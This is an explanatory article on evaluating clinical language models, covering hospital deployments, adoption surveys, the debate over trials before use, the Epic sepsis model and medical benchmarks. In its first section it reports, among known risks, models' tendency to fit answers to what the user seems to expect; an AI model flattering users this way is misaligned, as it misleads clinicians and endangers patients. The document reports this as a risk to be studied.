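# Evaluating language models in clinical use, and the risks of adopting them before their effects are known

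## What clinical language models do and how they came into use

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. A clinical language model is a large language model, or a product built on one, used in patient care. Hospitals and clinics use these models to suggest diagnoses and treatments, write up consultations, draft replies to patients and summarize long medical records. When a model advises a clinician about a particular patient, it counts as clinical decision support, a much older category of software that also includes programs that check medication lists for dangerous combinations. Clinical language models spread quickly after 2023, and many hospitals began using them before anyone had measured their effects on patients.

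### How a model produces an answer

Developers train a language model by having it repeatedly predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word or piece more likely. A second round of training makes the model more likely to give answers that people rate as useful.

When a doctor types a question, the language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most products make this choice partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which Bischof and colleagues gave real patients' medication lists to GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and asked for drug interactions.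 They found that identical queries produced varying output.

The basic procedure doesn't check the resulting sentence against the facts. The same calculation produces true and false statements in the same assured tone, so a busy reader can't easily tell them apart. The false ones are usually called hallucinations. Williams and colleagues, whose study Artsi and colleagues also summarise, had GPT-4 write discharge summaries for 100 emergency-department visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of error. Some 42% contained invented material, such as follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged, and 47% left out something clinically relevant, such as a murmur that the doctor had recorded. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so those rates are out of date, but models still make the same kind of mistake. Clusmann and colleagues, in a 2026 *Nature* review that the Else Kröner Fresenius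 Center for Digital Health's *Large Language Models in Medicine* summarises, still list plausible but incorrect output among the risks, along with models' tendency to fit their answers to what the user seems to expect.

### From a general model to a hospital product

A general model contains no information about the individual patient, and it can misinterpret local conventions. Artsi and colleagues point out that the abbreviation OD means "once daily" in Britain and the right eye in North America. A hospital product therefore wraps the model in other software that adds instructions and information to each question before the model processes it.

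Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel (2025) describe one such product in *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*. The Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, runs an openly available Chinese model, Qwen3-235B, on its own server, and doctors open it from inside the electronic patient record. Software puts the date, the hospital's location and the doctor's name and role before every question. It also adds the patient's age, sex, allergies, chronic conditions, medicines and immunisations, and dates each clinical item so that the model can flag outdated information. It then adds up to 20 signed documents from the hospital's files, within a limit of 50,000 characters, and the ten most recent letters and imaging reports from a regional exchange network. The model can also search the hospital's internal procedures and a selection of medical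 literature, and the software adds the results to the model's input. Supplying a model with retrieved material in this way is known as retrieval-augmented generation.

Retrieval gives the model sound material to work from, but it also limits what the answer can include. The model can't use a letter that falls outside the 50,000 characters, and software can't retrieve what nobody wrote down. *Where do large language models belong in clinical work?* (Štajduhar, 2026) gives the example of a patient who has stopped taking a medicine when the record doesn't show the change. An experienced doctor may notice and ask.

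The added instructions and documents also fit a tool to its intended use, which is the task, users and setting its maker specifies. Staff do not always keep to that use. *Uses of generative AI by non-clinician staff at an academic medical center* covers 30,503 conversations with a secure chatbot that one medical centre gave its employees. Non-clinicians started 98% of them, mostly to write emails and documents, but 5.9% of the interactions involved clinical decisions, which were outside the tool's purpose.

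### What an error can do

How a mistake reaches a patient depends on the task and on who sees the output first. Wrong advice on diagnosis or treatment can reach the patient fastest, since a doctor may act on it within minutes. A model can also fail to mention a risk. In the comparison by Bischof and colleagues, established interaction checkers found 280 clinically relevant interactions and GPT-4 found only 80, so a doctor who relied on GPT-4 would have had no warning about most of them. Record summaries carry a similar danger, because a doctor reads them instead of the whole record and won't notice an omission unless something else prompts a look at the original.

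Ambient scribes turn the conversation between clinician and patient into a draft note. The clinician took part in the conversation and can correct mistakes from memory, at least on the same day. A mistake the clinician misses enters the record, where the next clinician will take it for an observation and another model may later include it in a summary. Clinicians also review the replies that models draft to patients' messages, but patients usually lack the medical training to check them, and a false reassurance can keep someone at home who ought to come in. A chatbot that a clinic offers to its patients may answer them without anyone checking its replies, unless its designers build in a handover to staff.

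For all of these uses except the patients' chatbot, the standard safeguard is a clinician in the loop, meaning that a clinician must review the output before it affects a patient. The review is only as good as the clinician's time and information allow, and it can fail through over-reliance, when the clinician follows wrong advice.

Štajduhar considers the work around diagnosis, such as preparing documents and sifting long records, a natural domain for language models, and separates it from diagnosis itself, where missing information matters most. That makes sense for a draft that a clinician checks line by line, but less so for a summary, because clinicians often start a diagnosis from one.

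### How far use has spread

The fullest recent figures on doctors' use of AI come from the United States. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) collected answers from 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Of those who answered the question about their own practice, 72% used AI for at least one task, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The association's headline figure of 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The survey covers all kinds of AI, but most of the common uses are language tasks.

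| What US physicians use AI for | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of research and standards of care | 13% | 39% |
| Discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 20% | 30% |
| Billing codes, charts or visit notes | 21% | 28% |
| Chart summaries | 12% | 28% |
| Draft replies to patients' messages | 9% | 19% |
| Translation | 14% | 18% |
| Assistance with diagnosis | 12% | 17% |

Diagnosis has the smallest share of the seven, though a doctor who asks about the standard of care with a particular patient in mind is getting something close to treatment advice.

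Institutions buy AI largely for paperwork. In 2024, 31.5% of 2,174 US acute-care hospitals used generative AI (AI that produces text or other content) inside their record systems, and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The market-research firm Eliciting Insights later polled executives at 120 US health systems, a much smaller sample. In 2026, 75% of these systems had at least one AI application, up from 59% a year earlier. Adoption was 68% for note-taking and 36% for drafting replies to patients, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*.

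Some hospitals also provide their own general chatbot. *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot* reports that 13.6% of employees at Boston Children's Hospital signed up for the hospital's chatbot in 14 months. Among the clinicians who gave a reason, 17.4% wanted it for documentation and 6.2% for decision support.

None of this covers the public chatbots that staff use on their own initiative. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, call medical professionals' use of unauthorised tools "shadow AI". They note that in the European Union, general-purpose products such as ChatGPT have not undergone the assessment that the law requires of tools for clinical purposes.

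The extent of unapproved use is hard to measure. In a December 2025 survey of 518 people in hospitals and health systems, 17% admitted to using an unapproved tool and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care, according to EMARKETER's *Unapproved AI use in hospitals grows as doctors seek faster workflows*. The survey's sponsor, Wolters Kluwer (2026), sells clinical reference software. Because 262 of the 518 respondents were administrators, the share among people who treat patients may well be higher. For *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, Bagla, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invited all 70 clinicians who look after inpatients at one large US teaching hospital to take part. Two-thirds of those who replied had started using AI without institutional oversight, most of them for fewer than a quarter of their patient encounters.

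The highest figure comes from a March 2026 survey of 1,165 physicians in seven countries. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT tops physicians' AI tools, raising pharma visibility stakes* reported that about 92% used generative AI in their practice and 83% used ChatGPT. The 83% may include versions of ChatGPT other than the public one. The gap between this 92% and the American Medical Association's 72% probably has more to do with who was surveyed and how the question was worded than with any real change in the weeks between. In an Ipsos survey of 355 health professionals, also from March 2026, 48% used generative AI at work every day, but only 27% said their organisation had published a policy on it, according to TechTarget's *Survey: GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption*.

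### DeepSeek in Chinese hospitals

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that anyone could adapt and use commercially for free. The Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University had deployed it by 10 February. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care*, searched the websites and WeChat accounts of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals. They counted 37 deployments at 33 hospitals within a month of that first deployment, and 58 at 48 hospitals by late June. Nationwide, at least 300 hospitals had deployed it by early March, according to The Star's *DeepSeek's AI in hospitals is 'too fast, too soon'* (2025), and more than 755 hospitals and clinics had done so by May, by one count in The Wire China.

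Many of these systems were intended for much more than paperwork. Hospitals meant 35 of the 58 to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments, often alongside other tasks. They named no specialty for 41 of the 58, which leaves the intended use of those systems very broad.

The hospitals reported testing 21 of the 58 systems before deployment, and disclosed results for 13 and possible risks for five. No hospital published its test cases, its method or how it calculated its scores. The reported diagnostic accuracy was 90 to 100%, whereas published studies that checked DeepSeek's diagnoses against a known answer found between 62% and 88.9%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that hospitals may have used curated cases of their own, but outsiders cannot check this without the methods. Independent research could not fill the gap, because only two of the 27 studies they found had come out before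 April, half of the test sets held 21 cases or fewer, and no study examined a system that a hospital had installed.

A hospital may have tested its model without reporting it on its website, in some cases because of confidentiality agreements. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless believe that most hospitals went ahead without a comprehensive assessment, and the timing supports them, since the first deployment came 26 days after the model's release. They attribute the speed to the low cost, to social media and the fear of looking backward, and to rules that bind the suppliers of models far more than the hospitals that use them.

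Regulators and researchers raised concerns early. On 25 February, Hunan province banned online healthcare providers from using AI to generate prescriptions, according to Radio Free Asia's *Officials in China's Hunan ban online doctors from using AI prescriptions* (2025). That spring, Wong Tien Yin of Tsinghua University and co-authors wrote in *JAMA* that DeepSeek's plausible-sounding errors could lead to "substantial clinical risk". They added that hospitals preferred to run the model on site for privacy, but that this made them responsible for security, which they often lacked the means to provide, according to The Star. Wong said in The Wire China that the "whole chain" of training, testing and monitoring medical AI "has not been clearly defined".

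China's national policy continued to promote wider use. In November 2025, five Chinese authorities set the goal of making AI assistance with diagnosis and treatment nearly universal in primary care by 2030, according to Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025). LexisNexis China's *TC260 Seeks Comments on Guidelines for the Security of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2026) describes draft security guidelines from June 2026 that would keep physicians as the decision-makers. The state-run China Daily's *Medical AI deepens roots across hospitals* (2026) reported that more hospitals were developing their own models by October 2026.

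Doctors may not use the systems their institutions install. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Application, Educational Value, and Ethical Concerns of DeepSeek in Healthcare*, surveyed 571 medical professionals at 102 Chinese institutions. Of these respondents, 43.3% worked at institutions that had deployed DeepSeek, but 80.4% of all respondents had never used it for documentation. Even if all 112 who had used it worked at institutions with a deployment, they would make up only about 45% of the respondents there. The survey used a convenience sample, and these usage figures cover documentation, not diagnosis. Still, the number of deployments is a poor guide to how many patients' care involves a tool, and it does not measure how those patients fared.

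### Deployed systems under study

Real-world evaluation measures a tool's effects in routine care, with its ordinary users and patients. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) used a similar standard in their systematic review, *Large language models in real-world clinical workflows*. They included only peer-reviewed studies of tools used in live clinical settings, and excluded simulations and bench tests. They searched for studies up to April 2025 and found four that qualified.

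One study, at a Chinese hospital, used a model to extract data from records, which cut transcription time by 80.7%. The model was 98.72% accurate on structured medication data and 77.13% accurate on free text. Another study gave 162 clinicians draft replies to patients' messages. They used a fifth of the drafts and reported feeling less burdened, though they spent no less time on their inboxes. Transcription time and the use of drafts are process measures, which track what clinicians did or wrote. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, admission or death.

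The two remaining studies involved patients more directly. In a randomised trial with 2,164 outpatients at two medical centres, a chatbot that worked alongside reception nurses reduced repeated questions from 14.4% to 3.2% and raised satisfaction, but neither is a measure of health. Only the fourth study, of a GPT-4 tool for 244 people in group therapy in Britain, reported recovery rates, which were higher than with standard worksheets. Dropout was also 23 percentage points lower. People who used the tool more did better, but this is weak evidence that it helped, since motivated patients may both use it more and recover more. By the sixth week only 19.3% were still using it. None of the four studies evaluated advice on diagnosis or treatment, although diagnosis was the most common purpose of the DeepSeek systems in China's leading hospitals.

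The count of four dates from spring 2025, too early to include the Brussels deployment. Over five months of hospital-wide use, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with the assistant, and more than half of the clinicians used it at least weekly. Voluntary feedback declined once use became routine. Griot and colleagues chose not to measure clinical outcomes or time saved. They reasoned that this would require a controlled study, which they thought inappropriate for a first deployment.

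## The case for testing before wide adoption, and the case against waiting

Other researchers want controlled studies done first. Kristin Kostick-Quenet, who works on medical ethics at Baylor College of Medicine, and the legal scholar Sara Gerke argue in *AI in the hands of imperfect users* (2022) that at least some clinical AI tools should go through trials before general release, in the settings where clinicians will use them.

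The paper covers clinical AI in general, and one of its examples is a program that estimates a patient's chance of surviving a year after treatment. It came out on 28 December 2022, four weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Most clinical language models are newer than the paper, so each step of its argument needs checking against them.

### From imperfect users to clinical trials

The argument starts from the fact that a tool affects patients mainly through what people do with its output. One doctor may order a test after a correct warning, while another dismisses the same warning. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke describe a spectrum from outright rejection of AI to blind acceptance. A doctor may leave out something the patient needed by relying on the tool too little, or do something harmful by relying on it too much.

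This holds even more strongly for language models, because the user also writes the question. A survival calculator takes the same facts from the record no matter who uses it. But if one doctor asks a chatbot whether a headache could be migraine, and another lists every symptom and asks for the dangerous causes, they may get very different answers.

People also reason imperfectly, especially under uncertainty and time pressure. Many clinical decisions have no agreed odds, so people fall back on shortcuts such as deferring to an authority, copying colleagues or staying with the default. Urgency strengthens some of these habits, and computer advice can too, since a user may fix on the first suggestion and then look mainly for evidence that confirms it. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke cite studies in which doctors at all levels of expertise often failed to reject wrong computer advice, though in other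 experiments people were reluctant to follow algorithms.

All of this applies to any kind of software, but language models may make it harder to judge how much to trust the output. Users can compare a calculator's 70% risk estimate with what happens to their patients, but a paragraph of confident prose usually gives them no such figure.

The usual tests miss mismatches between a tool's design and its users, tasks or setting. An accuracy test compares a tool's output with a known answer, without involving users. A usability test involves people, but typically a small group of evaluators who judge whether the interface is clear, easy to navigate and satisfying to use. Neither would reveal that a tool designed for specialists misleads a junior doctor on a night shift. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke call for deeper testing to find such mismatches.

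Researchers make much the same complaint about AI today. Reiter (2026), in *AI in Healthcare*, thinks that benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, can screen out very bad tools but can't identify good ones. In April 2026 Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg wrote in *Nature Medicine* that much of the literature still measures algorithms on past or tightly controlled data. They added that research funding may favour novelty over rigorous study of clinical impact, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Is AI actually improving care outcomes?*

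Kostick-Quenet and Gerke conclude from these premises that developers should test at least some tools, chosen according to risk, in clinical trials that reflect the intended setting. They also want interfaces that prompt clinicians to reflect before accepting advice. They do not specify how risky a tool must be to need a trial.

This conclusion is the hardest part to apply to language models, because a trial in the intended setting requires the maker or the hospital to have a setting in mind. Nobody had named even a specialty for most of the DeepSeek systems in China's leading hospitals. Researchers can still test a general assistant at one task, such as treatment advice in a primary-care clinic, but a hospital won't learn much from the result about the assistant's other uses. A maker that wants to promote a tool for everything would need to run several trials or narrow its claim.

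### Why an explanation is no substitute for a trial

Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that explanations are unlikely to make opaque AI trustworthy, at least in medicine, although many regulators and researchers hoped they would. Kostick-Quenet and Gerke build on their work. Opaque models, or "black boxes", use calculations too complex for a person to follow. A common way to explain one is to train a second, simpler model to imitate its outputs. The simpler model might indicate that age and blood pressure mattered most for a particular patient.

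But the simple model was trained on the black box's predictions rather than the original patient data, and it matches those predictions only approximately. The factors it identifies may not be the ones that produced the result. Changing a few pixels in a scan can produce a different, even conflicting, explanation.

Babic and colleagues call what a doctor gains from this "ersatz understanding". It can do harm, because a simple story makes people confident and they readily fit it to what they already believe. Babic and colleagues compare medical AI with drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a medicine they prescribe, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts scrutinise it, which gives them good reason to trust it. Babic and colleagues therefore think regulators should concentrate on how a device performs when its intended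 users operate it, and put more weight on well-designed trials for at least some higher-risk devices.

Babic and colleagues make an exception for questions of fairness. If an algorithm decides who gets one of a few dialysis machines, they would use a model that people can inspect from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate.

Their technical criticism doesn't transfer directly to language models, which usually write their own reasons without a second model. But a convincing rationale can still accompany a wrong answer, and it may leave out some of what influenced the output. One advantage of written reasons over a list of weighted factors is that if they cite a potassium result or a guideline, the doctor can look it up. Only a study of users can establish how often busy doctors do.

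### The tool as part of a system

Regulators such as the FDA are used to reviewing products. In *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software*, Gerke, Babic and colleagues (2020) argue that regulators should look at the whole system around an AI tool. That system includes the staff who enter the data, the doctors who react to the output, the hospital's workflow and training, and the insurers who pay.

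One argument for testing before wide adoption comes from computer-aided detection, software meant to help doctors find breast cancer on mammograms. In the early 2000s, the US Medicare and Medicaid agency offered financial incentives to use it. A later study found that doctors performed no better with it, and in some ways worse, because of how they interacted with it.

An FDA discussion paper describes a program that watches a patient's heart signals, blood pressure and oxygen level, and alerts staff when the patient is about to become unstable. An update raises the alert 15 minutes earlier, with no more false alarms or missed cases. This improvement could still make care worse, because nurses who respond to the earlier alert may find a patient who still looks well, and after a few such visits they may start to discount the alerts. Insurers can also change a tool's effect, since a doctor's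 right to overrule the software means little if the insurer pays only for what the software recommends.

Gerke and colleagues suggest that hospitals treat adopting a tool like hiring staff. A hospital can't learn from an exam how a new doctor will fit into an existing team, and a good employer keeps assessing staff after they start. In the fullest version of this approach, regulators would authorise a tool for each hospital and its trained users, and revisit the decision as conditions change. Gerke and colleagues concede that today's regulators lack the expertise, resources and political support for this, and that it could limit innovation. They instead recommend fuller studies of how staff react to the tool, required training, monitoring, and trials in the settings where the tool will be used.

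Gerke and colleagues themselves point out that, under the system view, a tool that needs less human involvement may be easier to predict if people cause much of the uncertainty. Ezekiel Emanuel and Vinod Khosla have since gone much further. Sumant Ranji, who urges caution, reports in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that they argued in *JAMA* that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors working with or without it. Even if they are right, an autonomous tool would still depend on what patients tell it and on someone to carry out its advice, so it too would need testing where it is used.

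### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software, released a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. It used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted facts about a patient to produce a probability, and was not a language model. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the researchers who later tested the model blamed its wide use on loose federal rules and the ease of adding it to the record system.

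*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve, which is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. Guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases of sepsis, or 67%, even though it raised alerts in 18% of stays. Only about one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

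Much of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. Epic had identified cases by billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A model can do well by that standard even if it mostly flags cases doctors already suspect. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal government's and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, a member of the team, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to patients. Results also varied by hospital, with external scores for the model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

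Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past records. Nobody published an external test of it across several health systems until February 2026, when *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reported on 227,091 patient encounters at four of them. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version performed better than the old one at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

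By August 2025, 731 hospitals were already using the new version. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan result. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions with the scores hidden from staff, but the hospitals had come to depend on the alerts.

This history supports part of Kostick-Quenet and Gerke's argument. Hospitals adopted a tool before outsiders had tested it, and many kept it after independent researchers had published much worse figures than the maker's. But checking the tool against past records was enough to expose its weakness, and neither study measured harm to patients. Both studies left open whether patients do better when their doctors receive the alerts, and answering that would require a trial.

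### What waiting costs

Robert Wachter, head of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues for moving ahead. In *Stop Worrying, and Let A.I. Help Save Your Life* (2026), he compares AI with the care patients get now, which he thinks fails too many of them and costs too much. In Tradeoffs' *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), he adds that many Americans without good insurance can't get in to see a primary-care doctor or a cardiologist and end up in the emergency room.

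Shortages are far worse in sub-Saharan Africa, which lacks nearly six million health workers, according to The New Times' *Rwanda to benefit from Bill Gates' $50m AI healthcare initiative*. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Fortune* on a $50 million plan by the Gates Foundation and OpenAI to equip 1,000 primary-care clinics in the region with AI tools by 2028. If such tools work, every year of delay leaves some patients sick or dead who could have been well. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody files an incident report when a patient goes without a tool that would have helped.

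In *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, Topol complains that hospitals fail to use validated AI that could find extra signs of disease in scans they already take. This delay does real harm, but it comes from inertia after testing and is not a reason to skip the tests.

A trial can take scarcity into account, because its comparison group gets whatever care the clinic ordinarily provides. If the clinic has no doctor, the tool only has to improve on care without one. Scarcity also leaves fewer people to catch a tool's mistakes, and clinics can't assume that a tool will help. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Shows No Benefit Over Standard Care* (Pkhakadze, 2026) reports that a study in Kenyan primary care found no benefit over standard care. Money and staff time spent on an ineffective tool can't go to measures that work, which is the opportunity cost in the title of NAM Perspectives'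 *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (2026).

Wachter is less opposed to testing than his essay's title suggests. He wants close vetting of AI that acts without a clinician or runs machines such as insulin pumps. He also wants rules to ensure that tools that diagnose or counsel patients directly are accurate and effective. He approves of hospitals that started with note-taking, because an early failure in a high-stakes use could turn people against the technology.

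His real disagreement with Kostick-Quenet and Gerke concerns tools that a clinician supervises. He writes that he consults chatbots himself and reviews their answers carefully before acting, because they are on rare occasions "just plain wrong". Kostick-Quenet and Gerke give reasons to doubt that a tired doctor, or one working outside a familiar specialty, will be as careful, but neither side can settle that question by argument.

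A harder objection is that trials are slow. A trial can take years to plan, run and publish, and by then the supplier may have replaced the model more than once. A negative result may count against a tool whose newer version would have passed. Gerke and colleagues warned in 2020 that if regulators required new tests with users for every update, they would add cost and time and might discourage makers from improving their products.

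How far an old result still applies depends on why the tool succeeded or failed. If clinicians ignored good advice because it arrived after they had made up their minds, a more accurate model will fail the same way until someone changes the timing. If the advice was poor, a better model may well reverse the result. Researchers can distinguish the two if they record the advice and what clinicians did with it. A hospital could then check most new versions against past cases and repeat the trial only when an update seems likely to change how people use the tool. This only partly answers the objection, because an update like the earlier alert can pass every accuracy test and still change how staff respond.

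Many hospital staff already use chatbots without their hospital's approval. Australian mental health clinicians who took part in *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Use in Routine Mental Health Practice Among Australian Clinicians* (2026) warned that such tools can give wrong references and add, omit or distort details in case notes. Graham, Auger and colleagues, in *Towards safe clinical conversational artificial intelligence*, fear that patients facing long waits for specialists will also turn to free, unregulated chatbots. A hospital that holds back its own product may therefore end up with just as much AI use and no means of monitoring it.

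Unofficial use of chatbots is a good reason to give staff a secure one for drafting and searching, but a weaker reason to build treatment advice into the patient record. Clinicians may trust advice more when their hospital has approved it, and deference to authority is one of the biases that Kostick-Quenet and Gerke list. A trial can allow for unofficial use by letting the comparison group work as usual and recording how often its members consult chatbots. The measured benefit may well be smaller than it would be against clinicians who use no AI, but it will be closer to what the hospital would gain.

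### A worked example

The harms of adopting a tool too early and of waiting too long can both be counted in treatment failures, as in this invented example. A tool that advises on treatment would reach 100,000 patients a year for five years. It either prevents or causes 5 treatment failures per 1,000 patients, and nobody yet knows which. Over the five years, that means 2,500 failures averted or added. The evidence so far suggests a 70% chance that the tool helps.

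If every clinic adopts the tool at once and never withdraws it, the expected number of failures averted is 0.7 × 2,500 − 0.3 × 2,500 = 1,000.

The clinics could instead wait for a one-year trial. For simplicity, assume that the trial is conclusive and too small for its own patients to affect the total. The clinics then use the tool for the remaining four years only if it helps. The expected number averted is 0.7 × 2,000 = 1,400, so waiting is better by 400.

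A higher chance of benefit would change the answer. If *p* is the chance that the tool helps, immediate use averts 2,500 × (2*p* − 1) failures and the trial averts 2,000 × *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 5/6, or about 83%. Above that, the benefit lost by waiting a year outweighs the protection the trial gives. If Reiter is right that benchmarks only screen out bad tools, good scores alone are weak grounds for such confidence.

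The choice also changes if the clinics adopt the tool in stages. They start at different times during the first year, in random order, so on average half of that year's patients get the tool. Researchers compare the clinics that have started with those still waiting, and at the end of the year every clinic keeps or drops the tool depending on the result.

| Policy | Failures averted if the tool helps | Failures averted if it harms | Expected, at a 70% chance that it helps |
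|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate use, no withdrawal | 2,500 | −2,500 | 1,000 |
| One-year trial, then use only if it helps | 2,000 | 0 | 1,400 |
| Staged rollout in random order, then use only if it helps | 2,250 | −250 | 1,500 |
| Immediate use, with withdrawal after a year if it harms | 2,500 | −500 | 1,600 |

If the staged rollout produces results as clear as the trial's, it averts an expected 100 more failures, and immediate use without withdrawal is then better only if the chance of benefit is above 90%. The staged rollout also suits places where doctors are scarce, because no clinic waits longer than a year for a tool that works. A programme that needs until 2028 to reach 1,000 clinics has to put them in some order anyway, and could set that order by drawing lots.

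Immediate use with withdrawal gives the best result, but it depends on the hospitals discovering that the tool does harm. Once every clinic has it, no comparison group remains, and a change in the mix of patients could easily hide an effect of 5 in 1,000. Hospitals must also be willing to stop using the tool, and the long use of Epic's first sepsis model suggests they may not be. NAM Perspectives recommends that organisations set their stopping criteria before deployment.

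Expecting a conclusive answer within a year is optimistic. If 5% of patients ordinarily had a treatment failure, researchers would need roughly 30,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 per 1,000, and more if they assigned whole clinics instead of individual patients. At a 70% chance of benefit, waiting for a trial is better than immediate use without withdrawal only if the answer comes within a little over two years. Even a one-year trial would not be worth waiting for if a new model made both the tool and the trial's findings obsolete within two years and four months of the start.

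The possible harm may also be smaller than the possible benefit. Suppose the tool still prevents 5 failures per 1,000 if it works but causes only 1 per 1,000 if it doesn't, because clinicians catch most of its mistakes. Immediate use without withdrawal then averts an expected 1,600 failures, compared with 1,400 for the trial and 1,560 for the staged rollout. With the other figures unchanged, it averts more failures than the trial whenever the possible harm is below about 2.3 per 1,000. This is the reasoning behind a risk-based approach, which favours an early start for tools whose errors do little damage. For a tool that advises on treatment, though, the low estimate of harm depends on clinicians catching the mistakes, and a hospital can't know how often they do until someone has studied them using it.

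## Tests that put no patient at risk: benchmarks, past records and silent running

Developers and hospitals can learn a good deal about a clinical language model before any clinician relies on it. They can give it written test cases, run it on past patients' records, or run it on current patients' records while hiding its output from the staff who treat them. Each test is closer to ordinary practice than the one before, but takes more time and money.

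### Exam questions

The simplest medical benchmarks use multiple-choice questions like those in licensing exams. Each question describes a patient in a paragraph, and a program compares the model's choice with an answer key, so no expert has to grade the answers. Models now routinely outscore people on these exams, according to *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 39 benchmarks.

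An exam question is much easier than a consultation, because its writer has included only the relevant facts and guaranteed that one of the options is right. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that rewrote exam questions so that the correct answer became "None of the above". Leading models' scores dropped sharply, for example from 85% to 60%. The models had apparently relied partly on recognising familiar pairings of question and answer.

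Tests that use complete cases also don't show how well a model performs early on, when a doctor knows little and has to decide which tests to order. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 21 general-purpose models 29 published cases in stages, starting with age, sex and symptoms and adding examination findings and laboratory results later. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but every one failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions a doctor should consider.

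*A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) classified 519 studies of language models from the previous two years. Only 5% used data from real patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, mainly with exam questions. Bedi and colleagues compare this to certifying a car for the road by giving it a multiple-choice test. Nearly all the studies measured accuracy, but 1.2% examined how well models estimated their own uncertainty.

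Newer reviews of single specialties found real patient data in a larger share of studies. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found it in 24.1% of 187 studies, with the source unclear in another 25.7%. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* found it in 32% of 31 studies. The reviews cover different fields, so comparing them doesn't show how fast practice is changing. In each, at least half of the studies still used invented or curated material.

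A high exam score shows only that the model can apply medical knowledge once somebody else has stated the problem.

### NOHARM

More recent benchmarks score models' free-text advice for the harm it could do. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built one from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist about a patient. The figures below come from the latest version of the paper, released after June 2026.

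Physicians picked 149 candidates from 4,356 of these exchanges, and specialists approved the final 100, ten in each of ten specialties. To protect the patients, physicians altered incidental details such as exact ages and laboratory values. In 61% of the cases, the reviewers also adjusted the recommendations or added missing information, so the cases are somewhat tidier than the original exchanges. Each case also has ten variants with changes that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history.

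A model reads the case and writes an assessment and a plan. To grade these plans, Wu and colleagues compiled 4,249 actions a doctor might take across the 100 cases, from ordering a urine test to sending the patient to the emergency department. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, independently rated each action from 1 to 9. A doctor should take actions rated 7 or more and avoid those rated 3 or less, while those in between are debatable. Leaving out an action from the top group is an error of omission, and recommending one from the bottom group is an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if the action was rated 9 or 1 and all three physicians agreed.

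In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a serious reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised holding the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and the marking program found no errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, advised giving the next infusion more slowly, with protective medicines, an answer that Wu and colleagues present as weaker.

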